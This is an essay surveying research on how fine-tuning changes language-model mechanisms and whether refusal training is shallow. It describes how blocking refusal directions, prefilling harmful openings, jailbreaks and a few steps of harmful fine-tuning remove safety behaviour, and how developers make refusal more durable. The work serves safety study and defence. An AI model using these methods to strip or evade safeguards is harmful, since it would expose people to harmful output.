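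*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca". Earlier research had mapped the circuit for this task. Some heads detect that Mark occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from Mark, and heads called name movers copy Rebecca to the output.

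Fine-tuning on correct sentences made this circuit stronger. Chhabra and colleagues scored the model by how strongly it favoured the right name over the wrong one. The score rose from 3.55 to 11.56 after three passes over the data, and to 26.83 after 100. New heads joined the circuit, but they did the same jobs as the old ones, and at least one backup head became a name mover itself. The old heads still accounted for nearly all of the circuit's performance. After 100 passes, the original circuit running inside the fine-tuned model came within 0.41 of the enlarged circuit's score of 26.65. Fine-tuning reused the existing circuit and needed no wrapper, because it strengthened something the model already did.

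Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned the original model on sentences with the wrong ending, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Within five passes, the score fell to −11.06. The change was mostly within the existing circuit, as one might expect of a wrapper. But the name movers themselves now promoted Mark and suppressed Rebecca, so the old mechanism had not stayed intact. Even so, a few passes over the correct sentences restored the original circuit, and heads returned to their former roles.

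In GPT-2, the central heads had reversed their function and still recovered quickly. This complicates Jain and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning can't have meaningfully altered an ability that returns after a few training steps. A fast return shows that little training is needed to restore the old mechanism. Pruning or a similar test is needed to show that the mechanism persisted through fine-tuning.

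GPT-2 was already good at completing these sentences, which may have favoured reuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raised this objection in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* and chose arithmetic tasks that their models initially did badly on. Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, correctly answered 18.3% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning, and 80.5% after fine-tuning with one version of LoRA. On number sequences, its accuracy rose from 15.7% to 92.7%.

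Wang and colleagues mapped each circuit as a network of nodes (components such as attention heads) and edges (the connections between them). The nodes stayed largely the same, while the edges changed two to three times as much. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. They also saw edges change more than nodes both with full fine-tuning and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. They describe the result as a new circuit.

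Fine-tuning seems to have built something new, mostly out of old parts. "Replacement" doesn't describe this well, because a model that fails four sums out of five has little working machinery to replace. "Reuse" doesn't fit well either, because rewiring does more than adjust an existing mechanism. Some of the apparent rewiring may also reflect only small changes in edge scores. The circuit includes only the 5% of edges with the highest scores, so an edge can drop out just because its score slipped below the cut-off. Running the old circuit inside the fine-tuned model, as Chhabra and colleagues did, would help to show how much had changed.

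Circuit maps can also overstate how much a model depends on the components they identify. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined OLMo-2-1B, another small open model, at ten points in its pretraining. On a multiple-choice task about colours, late in training, removing a circuit made up of the top-ranked 10% of components did no more damage than removing a random set of the same size. Removing the top 30% did more damage, lowering accuracy to between 28% and 30%, compared with 38% to 63% for random removal. On the type of sentence that Chhabra and colleagues used, the model depended heavily on its circuit during the main stage of pretraining, scoring 50% to 70% on the paper's measure of necessity. After a final stage of training on curated text, the score was only 9% to 13%. If a late round of training can make a circuit that much less important, finding the same circuit before and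 after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model still works the same way.

### Reuse in larger models

The most thorough case for reuse is *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which examined how misleading cues change chat models' answers across several model families. For example, if a user adds "I think the answer is B" to a question, the model may switch from a correct answer to B. The study used four types of cue and included circuit analyses of models up to 14 billion parameters. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they have without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%.

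Gupta and colleagues found that most pretrained models already followed misleading cues in plain text, though people often blame this habit on the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In the chat format, the pretrained models seldom answered correctly even without a cue, so a cue had few correct answers to change. After fine-tuning on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B followed cues in chat at least as often as Tulu-3's supervised model, which had trained on 939,000 examples. The eight attention heads that mattered for following cues in Meta's own chat version of Llama also accounted for more than half of the changed answers in these lightly tuned models.

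A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made cues more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues ran the models from before and after that stage with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For cues that suggested an answer, the swap moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's behaviour. Swapping attention in random sets of layers had much less effect once those sets excluded the layers involved in the circuit.

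These results are consistent with fine-tuning reusing the pretrained model's circuit. Gupta and colleagues also tested this explanation directly by copying some of the key heads' weights from the pretrained model into the chat model, which barely changed the chat model's behaviour. However, they copied only part of each head and acknowledge that training may have changed the rest. The circuit also played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers instead of choosing a letter.

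According to Gupta and colleagues, earlier research often found that fine-tuning "strengthens, wraps, or bypasses" existing mechanisms, so a wrapper is one of several outcomes. The best evidence for it comes from experiments on small models with a shortcut planted in their data. None of these experiments tested refusal in a chat model.

### Explanations after the event

All of these analyses examined models after the training in question. Jain and colleagues could expect a wrapper because they had planted the shortcut themselves. With an ordinary dataset, nobody knows in advance whether an old capability is strongly or weakly relevant, because that depends on what fine-tuning can turn the capability into. Gupta and colleagues came a little closer to forecasting by setting pass-or-fail rules before they ran their swap tests, and they reported the rules their results failed to meet, but the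 rules applied to models that had already been fine-tuned. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues described their own method as, to the best of their knowledge, the first to predict a model's mechanisms before fine-tuning.

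## Is refusal a thin layer or an integrated part of a language model?

Refusal in real chat models looks thin by some measurements and less so by others. Safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, and a single direction in a model's activations can control whether it refuses. But researchers have since found several such directions in the same model, and have trained models that keep refusing when one of them fails. Part of the disagreement is over the word "deep", which people use for at least four properties:

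| Property | Question | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth | How far into an answer does safety training affect the choice of words? | Compare the model's word probabilities before and after safety training, at each position in a harmful answer |
| Number of directions | How many directions can control refusal? | Search for directions, strengthen or block each one, and see whether refusal changes |
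| Redundancy | Does refusal survive the loss of one direction? | Block one direction and count how often the model complies |
| Sharing | How much does refusal rely on machinery that also serves useful abilities? | Block the refusal mechanism and test other abilities, or compare its directions with those for other behaviours |

A model can score high on one of these properties and low on another, so anyone who forecasts that safety training will be "deep" has to say which property they mean before the forecast can be checked.

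### The first few words of an answer

Several of the researchers who found in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal later proposed an explanation. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training takes a shortcut by changing little beyond the opening of a response.

At each step, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Qi and colleagues took a harmful request with a harmful answer and measured, at each position k in the answer, how far a safety-trained model's probabilities differed from those of the pretrained model it came from. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

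D(k) = Σ P(v) · log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v. P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and Q(v) is the pretrained model's probability for the same token. If the two models give every token the same probability, D is zero. Suppose an answer could open with only two tokens, "Sure" and "I". The pretrained model gives them 90% and 10%, and the safety-trained model gives them 1% and 99%. With natural logarithms, D is then about 2.2. If, later in the answer, there are again two possible tokens and the pretrained model gives one of them 95% while the safety-trained model gives it 93%, D is about 0.004.

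Qi and colleagues ran this comparison on 330 harmful requests, pairing Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their chat versions. In both pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. Training can therefore bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by lowering only the probability of its first token. The model will then almost never begin a harmful answer, but it may finish one as readily as before. The chat models behaved much like this. Their rate of harmful output was normally close to zero, but it passed 50% when the answer had already begun harmfully.

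The pretrained models could already complete a refusal once it had been started for them. The pretrained Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer started with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by teaching a model how to begin its answer, and the chat version of Llama-2 did open with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

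Qi and colleagues suggest that nothing in ordinary training pushes a model to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for continuing one.

One weakness of the measure is that a chat model differs from its pretrained version in more than safety. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. Both the safety-trained version and an unaligned version diverged from the pretrained model at the first token and stayed different throughout, because the pretrained model starts answering at once. Only comparing the two trained versions with each other came close to isolating safety. In that comparison,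 the divergence lay mainly in the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded.

### Training that reaches further into the answer

Developers can increase token depth deliberately. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat extra training on 256 harmful requests. Half the time the model saw an ordinary refusal, and half the time it saw up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer followed abruptly by a refusal. Afterwards the divergence was much higher at later positions. When the answer already contained 40 harmful tokens, the model produced harmful output 4.5% of the time, compared with 57.0% before the extra training. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly.

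Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a similar effect by changing the order of the training data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the safe one. Their method works through the pairs in stages from easy to hard, where a pair counts as easy if the untrained model's own answer already resembles the safe option. To measure depth, they took 200 unsafe answers and calculated how much training had suppressed each token:

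δ(t) = log (probability before training) − log (probability after training)

Between token positions 20 and 100, mean suppression across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method. If these are natural logarithms, standard DPO made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and the staged method about 8,000 times less likely. So even standard DPO had a sizeable effect well beyond the opening. This is not very surprising, because DPO lowers the probability of the whole unsafe answer, whereas training a model only to imitate refusals does not.

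Total suppression roughly tripled in all three models, but the behavioural gains were more uneven. When an answer had already begun harmfully, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful output fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, while Llama-3-8B's fell only from 41.6% to 29.1%. A model can assign unsafe tokens a much lower probability on average and still produce them often enough to matter.

Neither figure concerns later fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar harmful prompts and five kinds of jailbreak, but in their main experiments they did not fine-tune the finished models for another purpose. Qi and colleagues did fine-tune their deepened Llama model. After training on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original chat model. After training on summaries of conversations, the rates were 2.1% for the deepened model and 23.4% for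 the original. This second gap depended heavily on one training setting. When both runs began with ten steps at a gradually rising learning rate, the rates were 0.6% and 3.8%. The deepened model had also received extra safety training, so token depth may not explain the whole difference.

*SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for models that reason in writing before they answer. It reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general questions, which the method's developers take as a sign of deep alignment. But high divergence along a safe response isn't evidence that the model would break off a harmful one. Comparing this result with Qi and colleagues' requires measuring divergence on harmful text like theirs.

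### A direction that pretraining had already built

Token depth describes what a model writes. The evidence for thinness in a model's internals comes mainly from Arditi and colleagues, who also investigated the origin of the refusal direction. They took the direction from chat models and measured its cosine similarity to activations in the corresponding pretrained models, which don't refuse harmful requests. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In the four pairs of models they show, harmful instructions produced activations much closer to the direction than harmless ones did, and the pattern was similar before and after chat training. They infer that safety training repurposed an existing representation.

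The direction is very unlikely to represent refusal in a pretrained model that never refuses. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger". When they strengthened it in the chat version of Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This is consistent with the direction representing harm, although the model may just have been repeating its usual wording for refusals.

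Together with the results on refusal openings, this suggests that the pretrained model could already recognise harmful requests and complete a refusal once one had begun. Safety training may have needed to do little more than connect these two abilities. The connection would resemble a wrapper in the strict sense that Jain and colleagues used for their toy models, since it takes the output of an existing capability as its input.

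The evidence for this account is still indirect. Similar activations before and after training show that the representation was available, but not that safety training depended on it. A better test would be to block the direction throughout safety training and see whether refusal still developed, much as Nadaf did with persona directions during harmful fine-tuning. Recent work on making refusal more redundant comes close to that test.

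### Several directions, but one point of failure

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that refusal depends on one direction. Arditi and colleagues had found theirs by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used gradients to search for any direction that met two conditions:

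- Strengthening the direction makes the model more likely to refuse.
- Blocking it makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, and leaves its behaviour on harmless requests unchanged.

They found regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*. A cone has basis directions b₁ to bₙ at right angles to one another, and contains every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ with no negative λ and at least one positive λ. They found refusal cones with up to five dimensions.

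The number of dimensions can differ from the number of separate mechanisms, because two directions at right angles in one layer can still influence each other when later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test, *representational independence*, which requires that intervening on one direction leave the other unaffected, and several refusal directions passed it.

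These findings are weak evidence that refusal is robust, because Wollschläger and colleagues define a refusal cone so that removing any direction in it makes the model comply. A five-dimensional cone therefore offers many ways to disable refusal and does not guarantee that the model has a backup.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, confirmed that the extra directions don't work as backups. In each of four models, blocking just one direction sharply increased harmful compliance. They call such models *fail-open*, like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. All six types of jailbreak prompt they examined weakened the same direction, by as much as 83%.

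To fix this, they train redundancy into the model. In each round, they find a direction that the model relies on to refuse, block it along with the directions from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse anyway. The training also keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones. After several rounds, the model has multiple directions that can each produce a refusal. Across five models, the six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models still answered 88.5% of harmless prompts.

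The experiment also shows that safety training doesn't have to reuse a model's old refusal directions, since the models learned to refuse with those directions blocked. Ordinary safety training may use an existing direction because that is easiest, and use another if the first is blocked. However, Coalson and Hong started from models that could already refuse, and used those models' own refusals as training examples.

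LoRA training with about 5% of the parameters worked as well as full fine-tuning, so a fairly small addition was enough to give a model several independent ways of refusing. Judged by that redundancy, its refusal is deep, but someone who looked at how much of the network had changed might call it thin. The main evaluation used only prompt-based attacks, so it doesn't show how well the added directions would survive later fine-tuning.

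### What refusal shares with other abilities

If refusal used the same machinery as a model's useful abilities, disabling refusal should damage those abilities. Arditi and colleagues found little evidence of such damage. Blocking the refusal direction lowered scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than one point on average across 13 models. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. All 13 models did worse on it, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

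That could mean refusal and truthfulness share some machinery. The test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which cautious and incautious models would naturally answer differently. But part of the loss came from imprecision in locating the direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients to find directions that reduced the damage by 40% on average. For Gemma 2 9B, the TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 rather than to 52.8. The accuracy of any estimate of how much machinery is shared therefore depends on the method used to find the mechanism.

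There is better evidence that different kinds of refusal share mechanisms. A model may decline a question because the answer would be dangerous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one unanswerable, one unsafe, and two near-copies that the model could properly answer. For each kind of refusal, they calculated the average difference in activations between the refused prompts and their answerable copies.

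Across six models, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were closest, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity near 0. A probe trained to tell unsafe prompts from safe ones could also tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that a model's earlier layers determine that it will refuse, and its later layers determine the reason.

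On this account, safety refusals draw on a more general ability to decline, which also helps a model admit what it doesn't know. A customer who trained a model to attempt every factual question might therefore also weaken its safety refusals. A good forecast of a later fine-tuning run should predict such side effects.

Researchers can also look for sharing during training by checking whether learning a task disturbs the refusal directions. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) defines an interference score for this. To calculate it, they take the change a training step would cause in a model's activations on a harmful prompt, and divide the size of the part that lies within the refusal directions by the size of the whole change. For five refusal directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random change would score about 0.035.

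When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, the score rose sharply. That isn't evidence that refusal shares machinery with useful abilities, since harmful examples train a model to do the opposite of refusing. The researchers also penalised changes along the refusal directions while models learned ordinary tasks, and they report competitive task performance with attack success rates close to those of the original models. This result is more informative, because if models can learn useful tasks while leaving the refusal directions mostly unchanged, those tasks probably don't depend much on those directions.

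Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, tried to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining within a single response. At each layer of a fine-tuned model, they calculate what the pretrained layer would have added to the activations and subtract it from what the fine-tuned layer really adds. They then total both parts over all the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and compare their sizes:

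TuCo = size of fine-tuning part / (size of pretraining part + size of fine-tuning part)

Three kinds of jailbreak lowered this ratio in seven open models, and it was lower for successful attempts than for failed ones. This fits the view that a jailbreak brings back the pretrained model's behavior. But the subtraction works for any fine-tuned model, even one whose fine-tuning thoroughly changed the mechanisms it had after pretraining, so it can't establish that safety training is a separate layer. It also includes everything else the model learned from fine-tuning, such as following instructions, along with safety.

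### Refusal is only part of harmlessness

Even if one direction completely controlled refusal, the model's harmlessness as a whole might not be a removable filter. If blocking a component makes a behaviour disappear, the behaviour depends on that component, but it may also depend on others.

Whether a model refuses also doesn't determine whether its answer is safe. Arditi and colleagues scored answers separately on whether they contained a typical refusal phrase and whether their content was safe. Blocking the refusal direction in Llama-3 8B lowered the refusal score from 95% to 1%, but 15% of the answers were still safe. Some of those were probably attempts to comply that were too incompetent to be harmful. Others may have resembled Llama-3 70B's response to a request for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat. With its refusal mechanism disabled, the model didn't refuse, but its response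 explained that no such evidence exists and why. In another case, Qwen 72B began with a refusal and then gave harmful advice.

Some models can apparently still behave safely without the refusal direction by following the system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before a conversation. Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content. With the refusal direction removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9% of harmful requests when it had no system prompt and 4.4% when it had the default one. For the 7B version, the rates were 79.9% and 22.6%. Later fine-tuning for ordinary purposes would tend to preserve the ability to follow instructions because it is useful. However, the effect of the system prompt varies a lot between models. Qwen models showed no such effect, and Qwen 7B complied with 75.5% of the requests even with Llama's system prompt.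 The system prompt also doesn't protect against someone who has downloaded the weights, since they can leave it out.

These experiments left out much of what harmlessness includes, such as not manipulating users and staying within limits when acting as an agent. Nadaf traced the broad misbehaviour of emergent misalignment to persona directions, which may not be the same as the directions for refusal. Accounts of safety training as a surface change are also still disputed. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes them as specific to particular models and interventions, and as "research hypotheses rather than settled explanations". Arditi and colleagues also warn that their finding may not extend to larger or proprietary models.

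For a claim about durability, though, the narrower behaviour of refusal may be what matters. A model that can no longer refuse will usually exceed the tolerance for harmful compliance, even if it remains honest, polite and well disposed in every other respect.

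## Does reuse of an old mechanism mean that safety training is easy to undo?

If a forecast says that safety training will redirect mechanisms a pretrained model already has, it is not safe to infer that the training will be easy to undo, or that it will be durable if the forecast says it will replace them. Durability depends on how much later fine-tuning it takes to change the model's behaviour back, whereas reuse and replacement describe what safety training did to the model. The inferences seem natural because a little more training might direct a reused mechanism back again, while replacement would seem to leave no old mechanism to go back to.

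### Four combinations

| | Cheap to undo | Costly to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reused mechanism | Refusal in ordinary chat models, which seems to draw on an older ability to recognise harm (real, though the evidence of reuse is indirect) | Refusal that runs on a check the model also needs for useful work (hypothetical) |
| New mechanism | Small add-ons that scramble a model's processing of dangerous text (real, but not a case of refusal) | A fresh network that learns to imitate a model with a suppressed ability (real, but not a case of refusal) |

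Results from ordinary chat models are the main reason it seems plausible that safety training is fragile when it reuses an old mechanism. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests already activate the refusal direction in pretrained models, and Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples can badly damage refusal. But nobody has shown that refusal collapsed in those runs because it reused an old mechanism.

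Removing a reused mechanism can also damage a model's useful abilities. For example, a medical model might estimate what a dose would do to a patient and use that estimate to recommend safe doses. Safety training could teach it to use the same estimate to refuse requests for lethal doses. Destroying the estimate would stop the refusals, but it would also make the model's dose recommendations unreliable.

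Real models may share machinery similarly. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) points out that a model must recognise a harmful request before it can refuse it, and that this recognition is itself a useful ability. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the weight changes produced by safety training, by training on maths problems and by training on harmful answers. In safety-tuned models, the changes from safety training overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from training on harmful answers. The study found no region of the weights that handled only safety.

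Even so, later fine-tuning could bypass the medical model's estimate, so that the model still recognises a lethal dose but recommends it anyway. Removing the refusal would damage the model's other abilities only if they also depended on the link between the estimate and the refusal, and neither study shows this in a chat model. The overlap could even make accidental removal more likely, since a customer's maths training would change the weights in the same directions that safety training did.

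Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues tested as an alternative to their own method, attaches LoRA add-ons at several layers. It trains them so that dangerous text produces activations at right angles to the ones it used to produce, while harmless text is processed as before. This mechanism is new and separate from the pretrained weights, yet it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Those articles could hardly have taught the model about biological threats, so the knowledge must have remained in the model despite the add-ons.

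*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests networks that have no old mechanism to reuse. Unlearning is training meant to remove an ability, such as reading Korean or doing multiplication, and models usually regain the ability quickly under further fine-tuning. When the researchers trained a randomly initialised network to imitate the unlearned model, the new network also lacked the ability but took much longer to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues note that these tests used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of fine-tuning to restore the ability, so they don't establish how well the method would work in a large model.

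In both real cases with new mechanisms, how hard the mechanism was to remove depended on whether the old ability was still there. Unless safety training removes the ability to comply with a harmful request, a new mechanism for refusing may be no more durable than a reused one.

### Why old behaviour might spring back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a general reason to expect old behaviour to return. It treats a language model as a way of compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a good code can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress the data.

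A model of limited size can't capture every pattern in its training data. Ji and colleagues assume that it learns a blend of its datasets, weighted by size. They prove that, as a small dataset from later fine-tuning grows, the model's compression of the safety data worsens faster than its compression of the pretraining data, by a factor proportional to the ratio of pretraining data to safety data. If there was 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, fine-tuning would weaken safety thousands of times faster than general language ability.

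Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weak spring stretches much further than the stiff one. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so further fine-tuning hardly changes what the model learned from the large pretraining dataset but changes what it learned from the smaller safety dataset much more. They call the model's tendency to return to its pretrained state *elasticity*.

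The theorem is an odd account of fine-tuning in some ways. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas in practice the later run comes last and usually contains no pretraining data. It assumes nothing about D₃'s contents except that they differ from those of the other two datasets. It also leaves out mechanisms, so it implies that safety training is fragile whether that training reused the model's existing mechanisms or replaced them. Ji and colleagues name another limitation, that the proof assumes a particular statistical shape for the data.

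Their experiments are easier to assess. If elasticity is real, training a model back towards its starting point should be easier than training it onwards. To test this, they fine-tuned pretrained models on three equal parts of a dataset in turn, saved a copy after each part, and collected every copy's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (*forward alignment*) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (*inverse alignment*).

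Training loss, which measures prediction error, was lower for inverse alignment in all 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three pairs of copies). On the safety dataset, the gap ranged from 0.0007 (0.2320 against 0.2327, for one pair of copies of Llama-2-13B) to 0.0432 (0.2277 against 0.2709, for Llama-3-8B). However, the two runs in each comparison train on different answers. If later copies write answers that are harder to predict, forward alignment will have the higher loss even when the model has no tendency to revert.

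The *rebound* experiment is more relevant to durability. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer, lost their safety faster, and ended up less safe. They might have lost it faster because they had more safety to lose, but that wouldn't explain why they ended up less safe. The same thing happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. The early drop was also faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

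If rebound were a general rule, doing more safety training could make it less durable. Guo and colleagues' results only partly fit that rule. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, a Llama model that had been trained on 256 extra safety examples was less safe than the original, but one trained on about 10,000 extra was safer.

Later evidence supports the idea that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its pretrained state, but shows that the choice of examples matters as well as their number. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples from Dolly, varying how they chose them. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 5.8% when they chose examples with medium-sized gradients, and to 18.4% when they chose those with the largest. Training on the large-gradient examples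 also moved the model's word probabilities closer to those of the pretrained model and further from those of the safety-trained one. Many of these examples were harmless questions that called for a terse answer, where the model usually gave a long one.

### Narrow refusals and varied refusals

Nor does the compression theory distinguish between one kind of safety data and another. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, developed a theory that does. They define an *alignment score*, S, as the probability that a model will give an acceptable answer to a prompt drawn from some fixed source. An ordinary safety test, which counts the share of safe answers, is an estimate of S. They then work out how one small step of fine-tuning changes S, and find that the change depends on two forces:

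- The *driving force* comes from the new training data. It raises S if the data resemble the model's acceptable answers more than its unacceptable ones.
- The *rebound force* depends on the model's current answers and works against whatever state the model is in. It tends to make a very safe model less safe, and a very unsafe model safer.

Both forces also depend on how much training on one piece of text changes the model's predictions about another. A *kernel* is a table of these influences. Huang and colleagues assume that the ratios between its entries stay roughly the same throughout fine-tuning. For example, if training on recipes initially affects a model's predictions about chemistry twice as much as its predictions about poetry, it would still have about twice the effect at the end of the run.

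Earlier experiments support the assumption for short runs. It seems least likely to hold when fine-tuning reorganises a model's internals, since that could change which texts affect one another. Huang and colleagues suspect that making alignment durable would require conditions their theory does not describe. The theory is therefore a better guide to how cases of reuse differ from one another than to how reuse differs from replacement.

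In the simplest version, the whole answer is a single token and the kernel is the *identity kernel*, which means that training on one token has no direct influence on the score of any other. Let p₊ be the probability of an acceptable answer and p₋ the probability of an unacceptable one. Let aᵢ be the probability of token i when the answer is acceptable, and bⱼ the probability of token j when it isn't. Then:

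rebound = −p₊ Σ aᵢ² + p₋ Σ bⱼ²

The sum of the squares measures narrowness. It is 1 if the model always refuses with the same token, and 0.1 if it uses ten tokens equally often.

A model might answer acceptably 90% of the time and have a sum of 0.3 for its unacceptable answers. If its developer trained it on a fixed refusal template, it might use one token for 90% of its refusals and another for the remaining 10%. The sum for acceptable answers is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the rebound is −0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about −0.71. If the developer used varied refusals and the model spreads them evenly over ten tokens, the sum is 0.10 and the rebound is −0.06. Both models would refuse equally often in a test, but the rebound is almost 12 times as strong in the model trained on the template.

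The difference arises because training on unrelated text lowers each token's score in proportion to its current probability. A single dominant refusal therefore gets most of the reduction, while ten equally common refusals each get a small part.

The rebound does no harm while safety training continues. If the training data match the template model's own refusals, the driving force is +0.82, which outweighs the rebound of −0.71. Once the developer stops safety training and a customer starts training the model on invoices, the driving force drops to roughly zero, but the rebound remains.

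Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, after a short round of training to follow instructions. They trained each model on the same harmful prompts with one of four sets of safe answers, from narrowest to most varied:

1. the single sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."
2. ten stock refusals, chosen at random
3. safe answers written by another model, Qwen3-8B
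4. those same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical

They then fine-tuned the models on unsafe answers or on ordinary Alpaca examples, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Models trained on narrower data were less safe to begin with. When compared at the same level of safety, they also lost safety faster than models trained on more varied data, even when the later training was on Alpaca.

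These results agree with the theory, but variety wasn't the only thing that changed. Unlike a stock apology, a safe answer written by a language model may explain the problem or suggest an alternative, which could also affect durability. Huang and colleagues also couldn't measure the two forces, because that is impractical in a model with billions of parameters. They present the experiments as checks on whether training goes the way the theory implies. A developer could use the theory to forecast that varied refusals will outlast a template, but not whether they will last for 100 steps or 10,000.

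The experiment also makes it harder to infer fragility from reuse. Huang and colleagues didn't examine the models' internals, but it is quite possible that all four sets of answers taught a given model to refuse through the same existing ability to recognise harm. If so, a correct forecast of reuse would have been the same in all four cases, even though durability differed.

### What earlier training leaves behind

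Some effects of safety training can remain even when later fine-tuning seems to have undone it completely. Huang and colleagues trained models on safe answers for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until their safety scores returned to where they had started, and then on safe answers again. Models that had trained longer on safe answers in the first round became safe more quickly the second time, although the unsafe answers had returned all of them to almost the same score.

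The traces were visible in the models' word probabilities. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the average log probability of a token in the original safe answers was −1.376 before any safety training. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal, it was −1.041, which makes a typical token about 40% more likely. The model gave safe answers no more often than it had before safety training, but it had kept some of what it had learned about how to write them.

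This helps a developer who wants to repair a customer's model, because restoring refusal should take less training than teaching it did. But harmful behaviour can also return quickly. When Huang and colleagues made models broadly misaligned and then corrected them with good advice, a few steps of harmful training brought the misbehaviour back. The same problem arises in safety training if the model learned to comply with harmful requests before it learned to refuse them. The fast revivals that Jain and colleagues saw in their small models could have a similar cause.

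### When there is nothing to revive

The strongest resistance to fine-tuning so far comes from models that never acquired the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a small language model to decide which of the flagged documents in the final phase of pretraining were safe to keep. The strictest filter skipped that second check and removed about 8% to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

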